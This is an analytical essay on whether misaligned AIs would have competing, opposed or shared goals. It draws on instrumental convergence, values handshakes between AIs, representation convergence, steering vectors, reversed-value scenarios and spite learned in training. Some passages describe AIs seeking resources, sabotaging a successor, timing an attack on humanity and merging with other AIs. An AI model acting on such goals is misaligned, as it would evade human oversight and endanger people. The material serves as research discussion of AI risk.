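Agents with broad, unrelated goals can also compete where no matter or energy is at stake. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated two agents moving around a 31-cell maze. One agent stood for a human and learned first, and the other stood for an AI that learned to respond to the human's fixed behaviour. Each agent received random rewards, independent of the other's, for every combination of their positions. The researchers then measured how useful each combination was to each agent, averaged over many random goals. Although the goals were uncorrelated,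 the usefulness scores were negatively correlated, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. In an earlier experiment on a nine-cell grid, the correlation between usefulness scores was about -0.5, and it rose to zero only when the goals had a correlation of about 0.2.

The details of the maze affected the result. When the agents could not occupy the same cell, short-sighted agents competed less, because both did badly when next to each other and so shared an interest in keeping apart. Far-sighted agents competed more, because the AI could trap the human in a dead end.

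These agents competed to control a shared situation, since a move by one changed all the rewards the other could reach. The paperclip maker, by contrast, cares where the staple maker goes only if that affects the supply of paperclips. The agents' goals are also of a kind that Arbital deliberately excludes. A utility function that gives an unrelated random value to every distinguishable outcome would be impossible to pursue in a world much larger than a maze. The experiments show that unrelated goals can produce competition even when materials aren't scarce, but they are poor evidence of how often this would happen between AIs with simpler goals.

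### Whether most goals need more resources

The fourth premise is a version of instrumental convergence. *Against Instrumental Convergence* objects that for every possible mind that would fill the universe with paperclips, there is another that would run the paperclip factory and then shut down or write fan fiction. Two AIs of the second kind could share a planet without conflict. Any sequence of actions, even a robot's endless twitching, fits some utility function, so a great many possible goals need almost no resources. Whether most goals can use more resources again depends on how we count them.

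Rationality alone may not favour acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence?* examines which choices rationality would bias an agent with arbitrary desires towards. It finds biases towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later, but none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources. The third bias might still lead an agent to acquire resources, because having more money or steel usually gives it more options. How much it would gain from them would depend on its goal and situation.

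*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also takes a middle position. It concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this may be of little use for prediction, because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* is more critical, and challenges the use of instrumental convergence to argue that AIs would seek power at all.

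Even if most goals were easy to satisfy, a few that weren't could still cause conflict. If each of twenty AIs has an independent 10 percent chance of wanting unlimited resources, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of them does. The others might each want only a small factory, but they would have to defend their factories or negotiate with an AI that wanted everything.

Two AIs with unlimited goals might also need different inputs. An AI that wants more coral reefs needs warm, shallow sea, while one that wants more digits of pi needs chips and electricity. They could both grow for a long time without competing. They would probably compete eventually, because both could use energy, and a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to make almost anything it needed from nearby matter. How soon this happened would depend on their technology as well as their goals.

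### Rivals with nearly the same goal

One forum writer argues that AIs could be enemies even if their goals were nearly identical. In this scenario, each AI cares only about maximizing one thing, so an AI that makes plastic paperclips and one that makes metal paperclips must eventually fight to the death. The same would be true of two versions of one program if an update changed the goal from blue paperclips to red ones. The old version would see no value in a universe full of red paperclips, so it would have reason to sabotage its successor before release.

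The writer models each AI's overall chance of success as its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of equally strong AIs it would then have to fight. Suppose the chance of defeating humanity starts at 1 percent and doubles every year. The AI should wait if the number of rivals grows more slowly than that, but if it grows faster, the AI should attack at once, because its overall chance will only get worse. Even then, the attack will almost certainly fail.

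By the fixed-resources test, the plastic and metal makers are indifferent to each other's goals, so the war would be entirely about resources. An AI that counts only metal paperclips values a plastic one no more than a staple. The goals sound close because people have similar uses for both kinds of paperclip. The cosine similarity also depends on how the goals are described. If the features are "metal paperclips" and "plastic paperclips", the similarity is 0. If we add a feature for being a paperclip, with three times the weight of the material, it becomes 0.9. An AI that really had this second goal would value the other's paperclips almost as highly as its own and would have little to fight about.

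One reply to the scenario is that the AIs making red and blue paperclips could agree on an intermediate goal that reflected their relative power. They might make purple paperclips together, or fill 70 percent of the universe with red ones and 30 percent with blue. The purple option would work only if each AI placed some value on colours close to its own. The 70/30 split would work as long as each AI preferred getting some paperclips of its own colour to risking getting none.

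People in these debates call such a deal a values handshake. *Values handshakes* traces the idea to the writer Scott Alexander, who imagined a paperclip AI from Earth meeting a thumbtack AI from the Andromeda galaxy. A war could destroy either of them, would use up resources on both sides and might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. A desperate loser might even destroy everything. If both AIs agreed that the paperclip AI had a 60 percent chance of winning, they could replace themselves with a single AI that turned the universe into a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), Yudkowsky similarly expects such AIs to reach agreements that give each at least as much as it could have won by fighting.

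Merging would yield more than dividing the universe in half if some resources suit one product better than the other. Suppose one asteroid could become 100 tons of paperclips or 50 tons of thumbtacks, and a second could become 50 tons of paperclips or 100 tons of thumbtacks. If the AIs cut each asteroid in half, they end up with 75 tons of each product. A merged AI would make only paperclips from the first asteroid and only thumbtacks from the second, and end up with 100 tons of each. Separate AIs could get the same result by trading, but they would have to trust each other to deliver.

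The AIs would need to write the merged goal carefully. If a ton of steel made as many paperclips as thumbtacks, a new AI that maximized 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks would make only paperclips, because each would add more to the total than a thumbtack. If the goal used the logarithms of the two numbers instead, the AI would make the 60–40 mix, because each additional paperclip would add less than the one before.

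Differences in belief are another complication. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties that build a machine to act for both of them but disagree about the world. He proved that if a deal can't be improved for one party without hurting the other, the machine must give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better predict its observations. Suppose the paperclip AI starts with a weight of 0.6 and the thumbtack AI with 0.4. If the machine then observes something that the paperclip AI had considered 50 percent likely and the thumbtack AI 75 percent likely, the weights become equal, because 0.6 × 0.5 and 0.4 × 0.75 are both 0.3. Each AI would have accepted this in advance because it expected to predict better than the other.

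Critics of the handshake reply that two AIs couldn't guarantee peace by contract any more than two superpowers can, because each would keep looking for ways to take the other's share. Defenders answer that an AI, unlike a person, could prove what it believes and wants by showing its code. But Carlsmith's doubts about whether neural networks could read each other's weights apply here too.

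## The argument that shared human data gives AIs goals about the same things

The shared-data argument starts from the fact that developers train their models on much of what people have written, and people have written far more about freedom, money and each other than about objects like staples. Models trained on overlapping text form similar concepts. A model's goals consist of concepts it already has, since training can hardly make a network pursue something it can't represent. The concepts that come up most, both in human writing and in the feedback developers give afterwards, concern a small set of subjects: people, suffering, freedom, status, knowledge and, increasingly, AI itself. If all this is right, misaligned AIs would usually have goals about the same few subjects. Each would then care what the others did about those subjects, even if every AI had all the resources it could use.

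The argument therefore rejects the premise that training picks goals at random. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, expects AIs to occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, as humans do, partly because AIs learn mostly from human writing. He compares this to real data with many dimensions, which usually fill only a small part of the available space. For example, photographs make up a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of pixels, almost all of which look like static.

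### How often few features produce agreement or opposition

In the random-weights model, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is 1/√n, where n is the number of features. The results with a few features are very different from those with 10,000:

| Features | Standard deviation | Pairs between -0.1 and 0.1 | Pairs above 0.5 | Pairs below -0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 10% | 25% | 25% |
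| 10 | 0.32 | 23% | 6% | 6% |
| 30 | 0.18 | 41% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 68% | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 20 million |

With three features, every similarity from -1 to 1 is equally likely, so half of all pairs of goals agree strongly (above 0.5) or conflict strongly (below -0.5). That share falls to about 12 percent with ten features.

The second row can still apply if AIs care about many more than ten things. Suppose each AI cares about 10,000 features, but the same ten supply 90 percent of the squared length of every AI's list. The standard deviation is then about 0.28, nearly as high as if the other 9,990 features didn't exist. But one broad subject may contain many features. Freedom covers speech, movement, religion and property, and an AI might want more of some and less of others. If ten subjects each split into ten independent features, the last row applies, and strong agreement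 and strong opposition become very rare. The split matters less if the features are correlated, for example if AIs that want people to speak freely also tend to want them to travel freely.

Strong agreement and strong opposition are equally common in every row. Shared concepts therefore make indifference rarer, but they don't make agreement more likely than opposition. Agreement would be more common only if the AIs also tended to have the same attitudes toward the shared subjects. Human writing might give them such attitudes, since most authors who mention suffering want less of it. Suppose there are ten features, a common part supplies 30 percent of the squared length of each list, and the rest is random. About 21 percent of pairs would then have a similarity above 0.5 and none would fall below -0.5, though about 11 percent would still be below zero. But a misaligned AI's training has gone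 wrong in some way, so it may not have kept the attitudes common in human writing.

Two AIs could also care about the same subject and still be indifferent to each other's goals, if each cared only about its own part of the world. Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their backyards. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but by ordinary liberal norms it is none of their business. Carlsmith calls preferences about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs "meddling preferences". An AI that wanted freedom only for its own users wouldn't have such preferences, and it wouldn't care how another AI treated other people. The shared-data argument therefore holds only if the AIs' goals cover the same people or places as well as the same concepts.

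### Whether separate networks form the same concepts

The idea that different minds would arrive at the same concepts is older than the recent measurements. *Natural Abstractions*, by Jenner, Lang and Chan, summarises the researcher John Wentworth's version, the natural abstraction hypothesis, as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. For example, in a box of gas, collisions quickly scramble the details of how each particle moves, so a few numbers, such as the total energy and the volume, contain nearly all the information that anyone could use to predict the gas's later state. A human, an AI and an alien would all benefit from tracking those numbers. The paper formally proves several of Wentworth's theoretical results, but criticises his research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

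The hypothesis is more plausible for gases and trees than for justice or status, which depend partly on human instincts and history. An AI that had learned only from physics experiments might have no concept of status. But the shared-data argument doesn't require the hypothesis for such concepts, because two models can learn the same concept of status from human writing whether or not it marks a natural division in the world.

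Researchers test for shared concepts by comparing networks' representations, the lists of numbers that a network produces internally for each input. They compare which inputs get similar lists, because the numbers themselves aren't comparable across networks. For example, if one network gives "dog" and "wolf" similar lists and "dog" and "tax" very different ones, researchers can check whether another network does the same.

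*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gave three reasons to expect this: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had representations more similar to each other.

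Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, the vision model found the ten most similar pictures, and the language model found the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption. The score was the share of the two lists that matched. More capable language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 showed strong similarity obscured by noise or large differences still to be explained.

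Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later disputed the rising trend in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They showed that larger networks can look more alike because of how similarity is measured. Some measures rise automatically as the lists of numbers being compared get longer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, recalculated the scores and used these as a baseline.

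They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, the correlation between the measure's score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how close those things are.

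The correction may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the trend can disappear when the correction is applied to the best match over all layers. When they compared only the middle layers or the last ones, the corrected score still rose or fell with the size of the language model in the same direction as before. They regard convergence of the whole pattern as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports evidence of wider agreement based on the shortest network of links that joins all the inputs. But Shi and colleagues calculated that about 88 percent of the links that two models shared in such networks joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one.

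In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raised a different problem. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Given a picture of a car, both might pick the same other car. With millions of pictures, the vision model may find a car at the same angle while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for a typical pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Shi and colleagues think at least part of this fall occurred because the test became stricter, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are much closer to the original.

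These disputes are mostly about whether a model trained on pictures resembles one trained on text. Misaligned AIs from different developers would usually all have learned from text, and the representations of text-trained models match much more closely. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models, from several families, descriptions of photographs. For each model, they ranked every pair of descriptions within a category of object by how similar the model's representations of them were, then compared the rankings across models. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, so the representations matched even on fine distinctions. However, the descriptions were of concrete objects, such as dogs, so the result is weaker evidence that models share abstract concepts such as freedom. Huh and colleagues had earlier asked how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

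*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the overall evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured similarity may come from spurious correlations, and argues for more attention to how representations function within a working system.

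### Moving concepts from one model to another

Experiments with steering vectors come closer to what the critics want. A steering vector is a list of numbers that represents a concept inside a particular model. To make one for happiness, researchers can give the model many pairs of prompts that ask it to pretend to be happy in one and sad in the other, then average the differences in its internal activity. Adding the vector to that activity while the model writes makes its text more cheerful.

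Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested whether a vector from one model would work in another. They ran both models on the same sentences, fitted a linear transformation from one model's activity to the other's, and applied it to the vector. They tested eleven concepts and three models, two from Meta's Llama series and one from Alibaba's Qwen series. The concepts included happiness, fear, fairness, harmfulness, survival instinct and coordination with other AIs, which are much closer to the subjects of the shared-data argument than descriptions of dogs are.

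The borrowed vectors worked about as well as the model's own. Without steering, none of Llama 2's answers to a set of test prompts were harmful. Steering it with its own harmfulness vector made 96 percent harmful, as did using the vector from either of the other two models. The probability it gave answers expressing a survival instinct rose from 34 percent to 60 percent with any of the three models' vectors. A vector from a Qwen model with half a billion weights could also steer one with seven billion. The results for sycophancy and fairness are less informative, because the sycophancy vectors had little effect even in the models they came from, and the fairness test only counted words such as "women" and "female".

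Other experiments support the main finding. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) transferred concepts from a map based on Google's Gemma into a Llama model, and the translated vectors scored 5.6 points lower than native ones on the study's measure of steering. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) found that features from a Gemma model with two billion weights kept their effect in one with nine billion. This second result is weaker evidence about independent AIs, because both models come from the same developer.

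These experiments also show why a shared concept doesn't imply a shared goal. Huang and colleagues added a harmfulness vector and got harmful text. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), researchers subtracted a transferred vector from a model's activity to make its text less toxic. A model needs some representation of insults both to insult people and to avoid insulting them. Two AIs could have the same concept of fear, yet one could want people to feel as much of it as possible and the other as little as possible.

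### Whether shared concepts lead to shared subjects

Models that learn from human text acquire concepts of staples and paperclips as well as freedom and suffering. If training picked a goal at random from a shared vocabulary of 10,000 concepts, two AIs would be no more likely to care about the same thing than they are under the random-goals argument. The shared-data argument therefore depends on its claim that goals concentrate on a few subjects, and the evidence about representations doesn't test that claim.

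Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that an AI would come to care a little about free people getting what they want just because human writing mentions it fairly often. They discuss this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People can come to care about almost any concept they encounter, but Yudkowsky and Soares mostly guess that AIs won't acquire preferences so freely from their training text.

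Concepts may also converge more than goals do. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions. If a model predicts that a dropped glass will float, the text it is trained on will usually contradict it, and training will adjust its weights. A goal can't be wrong in this way, and training doesn't correct an unintended goal that earns a high score. Two models could therefore have nearly identical pictures of the world and still have different goals.

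The best argument that AIs' goals will concentrate on the same things comes from what developers reward. If raters score answers for honesty, helpfulness and avoiding harm, a goal that earns high scores probably has something to do with people, even if it isn't the intended one. Wanting approval and wanting to tell the truth are different goals, but both involve other people. Automatic checks provide less support for the argument. When the score depends on whether code passes its tests, the easiest unintended goal to acquire may be passing tests or getting a high score. Two AIs that each wanted only a high score for itself would be indifferent to each other. As more of training consists of such tasks, a smaller share of goals might be about people.

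### Goals that match no human concept

A goal might also concern something that people have no word for. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared AI training with human evolution. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led them to eat healthily in their environment. Once people could manufacture Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them away from healthy food. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might end up wanting some feature of helpful conversations that it could produce more efficiently without people.

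*If AIs are trained on human data*, on the book's website, also responds to the shared-data argument. It says that such training does make AIs more inclined to care about human concepts, "but this doesn't help much." It compares this to monkeys at typewriters, which would be astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* if someone changed each typing error to the nearest real word, but whose chances would still be hopeless. Human data likewise raises the chance that an AI will care about people in the right way, but doesn't make it likely.

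The monkey analogy is a stronger objection to the hope that an AI will be kind than to the claim that two unkind AIs would have goals about the same things. For their goals to agree or clash, the AIs only have to care about some of the same things, and neither needs kind values for that. Correcting the monkeys' spelling does give their pages a common vocabulary, but two pages of random English words may still have no subject in common. Similarly, AIs trained on the same human data could share concepts and still care about different things.

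AIs could also share strange goals. In Soares's example, nearly everyone likes sugar because everyone's ancestors went through much the same process. If similar training gave two AIs the same taste for some odd feature of conversations, their goals could agree even though no person would understand what they wanted. Soares's comparison is therefore a reason to doubt that AIs' goals would be about freedom or suffering, but only a weak reason to think that different AIs' goals would be unrelated.

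### Whether extreme optimization would make similar goals unrelated

Even goals that use the same human concepts might favour very different outcomes when very powerful AIs pursue them. In the essay that quotes Yudkowsky, Carlsmith discusses an idea called extremal Goodhart, named after the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim for it. Two goals may favour the same outcomes among familiar options, but a powerful optimizer searches a much larger set, where the best outcome by one goal may be no better by the other than one picked at random. Yudkowsky gives the example of an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness. He says that if someone begins to change the description, the value of what an AI would build from it falls rapidly.

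Carlsmith applies this to people who agree about nearly everything. Classical utilitarians want to maximize pleasure minus suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. In daily life they support many of the same causes, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians could disagree about which state counts as the best pleasure. Each faction would want to turn all matter into its own version of that pleasure, which Carlsmith labels hedonium-1, hedonium-2 and so on. By the fixed-resources test, these factions would be as indifferent to each other's success as the paperclip maker and the staple maker, and would compete for the same atoms.

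A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose two AIs each give up to 100 points for human happiness and up to 10 for something only that AI values, such as a particular kind of computer. If happiness and the two unshared values vary independently and evenly over these ranges, the correlation between the AIs' utilities is 0.99. If better technology then lets each unshared value supply up to 10,000 points, while happiness still supplies at most 100, the correlation falls to 0.0001, even though neither AI's goals have changed. But if the unshared values stay at 10 points and happiness can rise to 10,000, the correlation becomes almost exactly 1. In this model, better technology lowers the correlation only if it raises the maximum points from the unshared values by a larger factor than the maximum from happiness.

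Carlsmith doesn't claim to know which case is typical. He says the argument needs a much better account of when and why the correlation breaks down, and he thinks a great many people, given such power, would create something far better than paperclips. The measurements of representations are weak evidence either way, because the language models that agreed so closely were ranking descriptions of ordinary photographs. Nobody has tested whether they would agree about a galaxy rebuilt to make its inhabitants as happy as possible.

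If the objection is right, it weakens opposition as well as agreement. Suppose one AI wants as much hedonium-1 as possible, and another wants as little pleasure as possible but defines pleasure as hedonium-2. Their goals conflict while the only pleasures are human ones that fit both definitions. But if the first AI fills its share of the universe with pure hedonium-1, which the second doesn't count as pleasure, the second has no reason to object. Only goals opposed under exactly the same definition would stay opposed however powerful the AIs became, as when one AI wants to make paperclips and another wants to melt those same paperclips.

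The objection also assumes that AIs maximize something without limit and have the power to rebuild the world. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that people don't need to build AIs whose long-term goals would be safe to optimize extremely hard, and focuses more on AIs of intermediate ability. Such AIs would mostly choose among outcomes that people already know and have written about, and two slightly different ideas of freedom would usually favour the same one.

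## How goals about the same things can come to be opposed

In the random-weights model, two AIs that care about the same thing are as likely to be opposed as to agree. But training doesn't set each weight at random. If it gives most AIs the same attitudes, two AIs will be opposed only if at least one of them turns out differently from the rest. An error might reverse or distort one AI's values, or two AIs might adopt rival human doctrines. An AI might also come to want others to fail, whatever they are trying to do.

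### Reversed values

Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, uses the term "near miss" for an AI that is aligned almost correctly with human values, but with a small error that could be disastrous. In his simplest example, SignFlip, he assumes that a utility function V captures everything humanity values and that an AI contains a perfect representation of it. People tell the AI to maximize V, but a cosmic ray hits the computer and turns V into -V. The AI then seeks the worst possible outcome by human standards, and the more accurately V represents those standards, the worse the outcome is.

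Tomasik hopes that SignFlip is unrealistic, since error-correcting memory can deal with cosmic rays. He finds human mistakes slightly more worrying, such as the minus signs he sometimes lost in college physics problems, though independent teams could each specify the function and compare results. As a real example, he cites a 2016 exchange in which an aide asked the IT staff of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign whether an email to its chairman, John Podesta, was genuine. The staff member who answered meant to type "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

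Current models have no single V that a cosmic ray could reverse. A reversal would have to come through training, for example from a bug that rewarded the answers raters had marked as cruel. The network would already have the concepts it needed. In the steering experiments described above, adding a concept's vector and subtracting it pushed a model's text in opposite directions. Developers would probably notice an openly cruel model, so a reversal would be more likely to last if it appeared only in situations they hadn't tested.

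Reversals also make two AIs opposed only if they affect just one of them. If each AI independently has a probability q of being reversed, the chance that exactly one of a pair is reversed is 2q(1 - q). That is about 2 percent of pairs when q is 1 percent, and 18 percent when q is 10 percent. Two reversed AIs would agree, even in some cases where their original goals would have clashed. For example, classical and negative utilitarians want different futures, but as Tomasik points out, both theories have the same worst outcome. If an error reversed an AI of each kind, both would try to create as much suffering as possible.

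Tomasik also suggests a cruder model, in which a near-miss AI has human values plus some random noise. Noise reverses weak values more easily than strong ones, so an aversion to torture might survive errors that would reverse a mild preference for wilderness. Suppose human data would give every AI a weight of 1 on some value, and training adds a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 2 percent of AIs would have a negative weight, and about 4 percent of pairs would have weights of opposite sign. With a standard deviation of 1, these figures rise to 16 and 27 percent.

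### Wanting more or less of something rare

A reversal does far more damage to some goals than to others. Let 1 stand for the most suffering the future could contain, and suppose, as Tomasik does for illustration, that it would contain only 10⁻⁶ by default. An AI that prevents all suffering can then reduce the total by only 10⁻⁶, while a reversed one can raise it by almost 1. If the probability of reversal is q, the expected reduction in suffering is

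(1 - q)10⁻⁶ - q(1 - 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁶ - q.

Building the AI would therefore be expected to increase suffering if the chance of a reversal were greater than one in a million. The result is very different for paperclips, which are also rare compared with how many there could be. With the same numbers, the expected increase in paperclips from building a paperclip maximizer is

(1 - q)(1 - 10⁻⁶) - q10⁻⁶ = 1 - 10⁻⁶ - q.

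The calculation about suffering comes out positive unless a reversal is almost certain, but Tomasik calls it simplistic. He has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does harm overall, though he suspects its effect is quite positive among people who can research such questions.

Because of the same asymmetry, if two opposed AIs divided the universe in half, the one that wanted less of something would have more to fear from the other. A paperclip maximizer would barely mind a minimizer taking the other half, since that half would have contained hardly any paperclips anyway. But the minimizer would find the division terrible, because the maximizer would fill its half with paperclips. The same is true of an AI that wanted to prevent suffering, if the other AI wanted as much of it as possible. The first AI could clear its own half, but the other half would contain 500,000 times as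 much suffering as the whole universe would have had without either AI.

### Distorted values

Values can become opposed without a complete reversal. In Tomasik's second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures it makes have abnormal brains and may suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The suffering would be much less concentrated than in SignFlip, since the AI would produce it only by accident. Tomasik thinks this example is perhaps slightly more realistic than SignFlip, though still too simple.

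An AI with the correct idea of happiness would be opposed, by the fixed-resources test, to an AI with a mistaken one, because it would be worse off if the second AI filled its own share of the universe with miserable minds. The opposition might not be mutual, since the second AI could be indifferent to healthy minds, or even value them somewhat if they partly fitted its definition of happiness.

Tomasik expects the risk of a near miss to rise and then fall as alignment research progresses. With no such research, AIs would want things like paperclips, which have nothing to do with human values, and with perfect research they would want what people want. Opposition between AIs might rise and fall in a similar way, since two AIs can want opposite things only if they care about some of the same things.

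Near misses happen between people too. In another of Tomasik's examples, Anthony spreads compassion for animals, hoping that more people will protect them and their environment. He persuades Briana, who comes to care deeply about suffering. She sees how much misery there is in the wild, decides that the best way to reduce it is to have less wilderness, and campaigns against the habitats Anthony wants to protect. If she had taken up an unrelated interest instead, such as stamp collecting, she would not have opposed him.

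Briana's concern for animals is exactly what Anthony wanted, and their goals look similar. Let h be the amount of habitat and s the amount of suffering, and suppose Anthony's utility is h - s and Briana's is -s. Their weights on h and s have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. But if every unit of habitat unavoidably brings half a unit of suffering, Anthony's utility is 0.5h and Briana's is -0.5h, so the correlation between them is -1. Both would still welcome a way to cure diseases in wild animals, because it would reduce suffering.

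This example assumes that Anthony values habitat for its own sake. If he wanted it only because he thought wild animals were happy there, he and Briana would share a final goal and disagree about the facts, which better evidence might settle. Two AIs could develop either kind of disagreement from similar training in kindness to animals, if one also learned to value nature and the other didn't. Much less would have to go wrong than in SignFlip, since each AI might behave exactly as its developers wanted until someone asked it what to do about wilderness.

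### Rival human doctrines

People disagree about religion, politics and morality, and a model learns from all sides of these arguments. Two AIs could become opposed in this way only if their later training made one doctrine the first AI's own goal and a rival doctrine the second's.

Some rival doctrines would not make AIs opposed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and co-authors, borrows the term "resource-compatible" for values that the same resources can satisfy at once. An AI that cared only about bliss and one that cared only about wisdom could create a society of people who were both blissful and wise. But no such compromise could satisfy both an AI that wanted to eliminate a group of people and one that wanted to protect them.

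The essay defines ideological fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. Fanatics typically care a great deal about how other people live, which Carlsmith calls a meddling preference. Two AIs with rival fanatical goals might therefore object to what happened in each other's territory even after dividing the world between them. Each might also treat something as sacred and refuse to trade it for anything. The essay's example is the competing claims of Jews and Muslims to the site in Jerusalem that contains the Temple Mount and the Al-Aqsa Mosque.

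The paper also speculates that members of a fanatical movement might compete to prove their devotion, and that hatred could lead them to seek the opposite of whatever their enemies valued. This would reverse a value without any technical error. But ideological enemies can cooperate for a time, as Hitler and Stalin did for almost two years before Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

Althaus and his co-authors very roughly estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or about 6 to 12 percent of humanity, are ideological fanatics. They don't estimate how likely an AI is to become one. They worry mainly that fanatics will control obedient AIs, and they think this may lead to worse futures than misaligned AIs would. Two such AIs would be opposed because the fanatics controlling them were, so they fall mostly outside the question of unintended goals. But training could make an AI devoted to a doctrine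 when its makers wanted it to be devoted to them. For example, an AI built to serve a particular leader might keep enforcing his old views after he changed his mind.

Like AIs that want power, AIs built to serve rival states or companies could have opposed goals. Two such AIs would be opposed if each wanted its own company to be the largest, but not if each only wanted its company to prosper. A developer that rewarded an AI for winning contracts from a competitor could produce either goal, or a desire for the competitor to fail, because an AI with any of the three would score well in training.

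Developers' models already differ in some visible ways. In July 2025 Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic text and called itself "MechaHitler", and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek have censored topics in line with the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda. Neither case shows that a model has a lasting political goal. Another incident suggests that training on the same text can give models the same attitudes, against their developers' wishes. When xAI released Grok 3, its engineers had trouble stopping it from mentioning Musk when people asked who spread the most disinformation. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* presumes this happened because Grok's training text contained so much criticism of him.

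In an online discussion, Althaus argues that rival values could matter more as AI makes the world richer. People now argue largely about means, such as how to create jobs. If there were plenty for everyone, more of the remaining disagreements would be about final values, which might leave no room for compromise. The same would be true of AIs, since opposed goals would remain opposed even if abundance ended competition for resources.

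### What spite is

Unlike these other routes, spite can make two AIs opposed whatever else they want. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". A spiteful agent might want to frustrate everyone, only those who have wronged it, or only members of a particular group. An AI that was spiteful towards the paperclip maker would want fewer paperclips simply because the paperclip maker wanted more, even if it had no other interest in paperclips. It would have a positive λ in the bargaining model above, so it would also have less to gain from peace.

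A sadistic agent, by contrast, wants others to suffer. If the paperclip maker has no feelings, a spiteful AI gains from melting the maker's paperclips, but a sadistic one doesn't. Spite and sadism often go together in people, who usually want their enemies to feel the loss.

Spite also differs from punishment used as a means to an end. An AI might destroy a thief's tools so that the thief couldn't steal again, or so that others would be afraid to try. If it would destroy them even when the thief was never going to steal again and nobody else would find out, it probably wants the punishment for its own sake. Macé and colleagues want AIs to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, so they regard telling these cases apart as an unsolved problem in training spite away.

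### How training might produce spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might favour spite, one of which is that a reputation for spite can be useful. Suppose two AIs play the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, they crash and get 0. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. Suppose also that the first AI is spiteful and judges each outcome by its own points minus λ times its rival's, where λ is positive. If its rival swerves, it prefers to drive on. If its rival drives on, swerving scores 1 - 5λ and crashing scores 0, so it prefers to crash if λ is above 0.2. Above that level, it drives on whatever its rival does. A rival that knows this does best to swerve, which gives the spiteful AI 5 points.

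Training that rewarded points could therefore make an AI more spiteful, even though nobody wanted it to be. But this works only if other players can tell which AIs are spiteful. Macé and colleagues cite a theoretical result that evolution doesn't favour preferences about other agents' payoffs if those agents can't observe the preferences. Also, two spiteful AIs would crash into each other every time.

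Training can also reward spite directly. If developers train several AIs together and keep only the one with the highest score, an AI can win by lowering the others' scores. If it loses one point by sabotaging a rival who loses three, it gains two points relative to that rival. The AI might therefore learn to want its rivals to do badly. Macé and colleagues suggest that developers select AIs by their own scores instead of their rank, and replace zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills.

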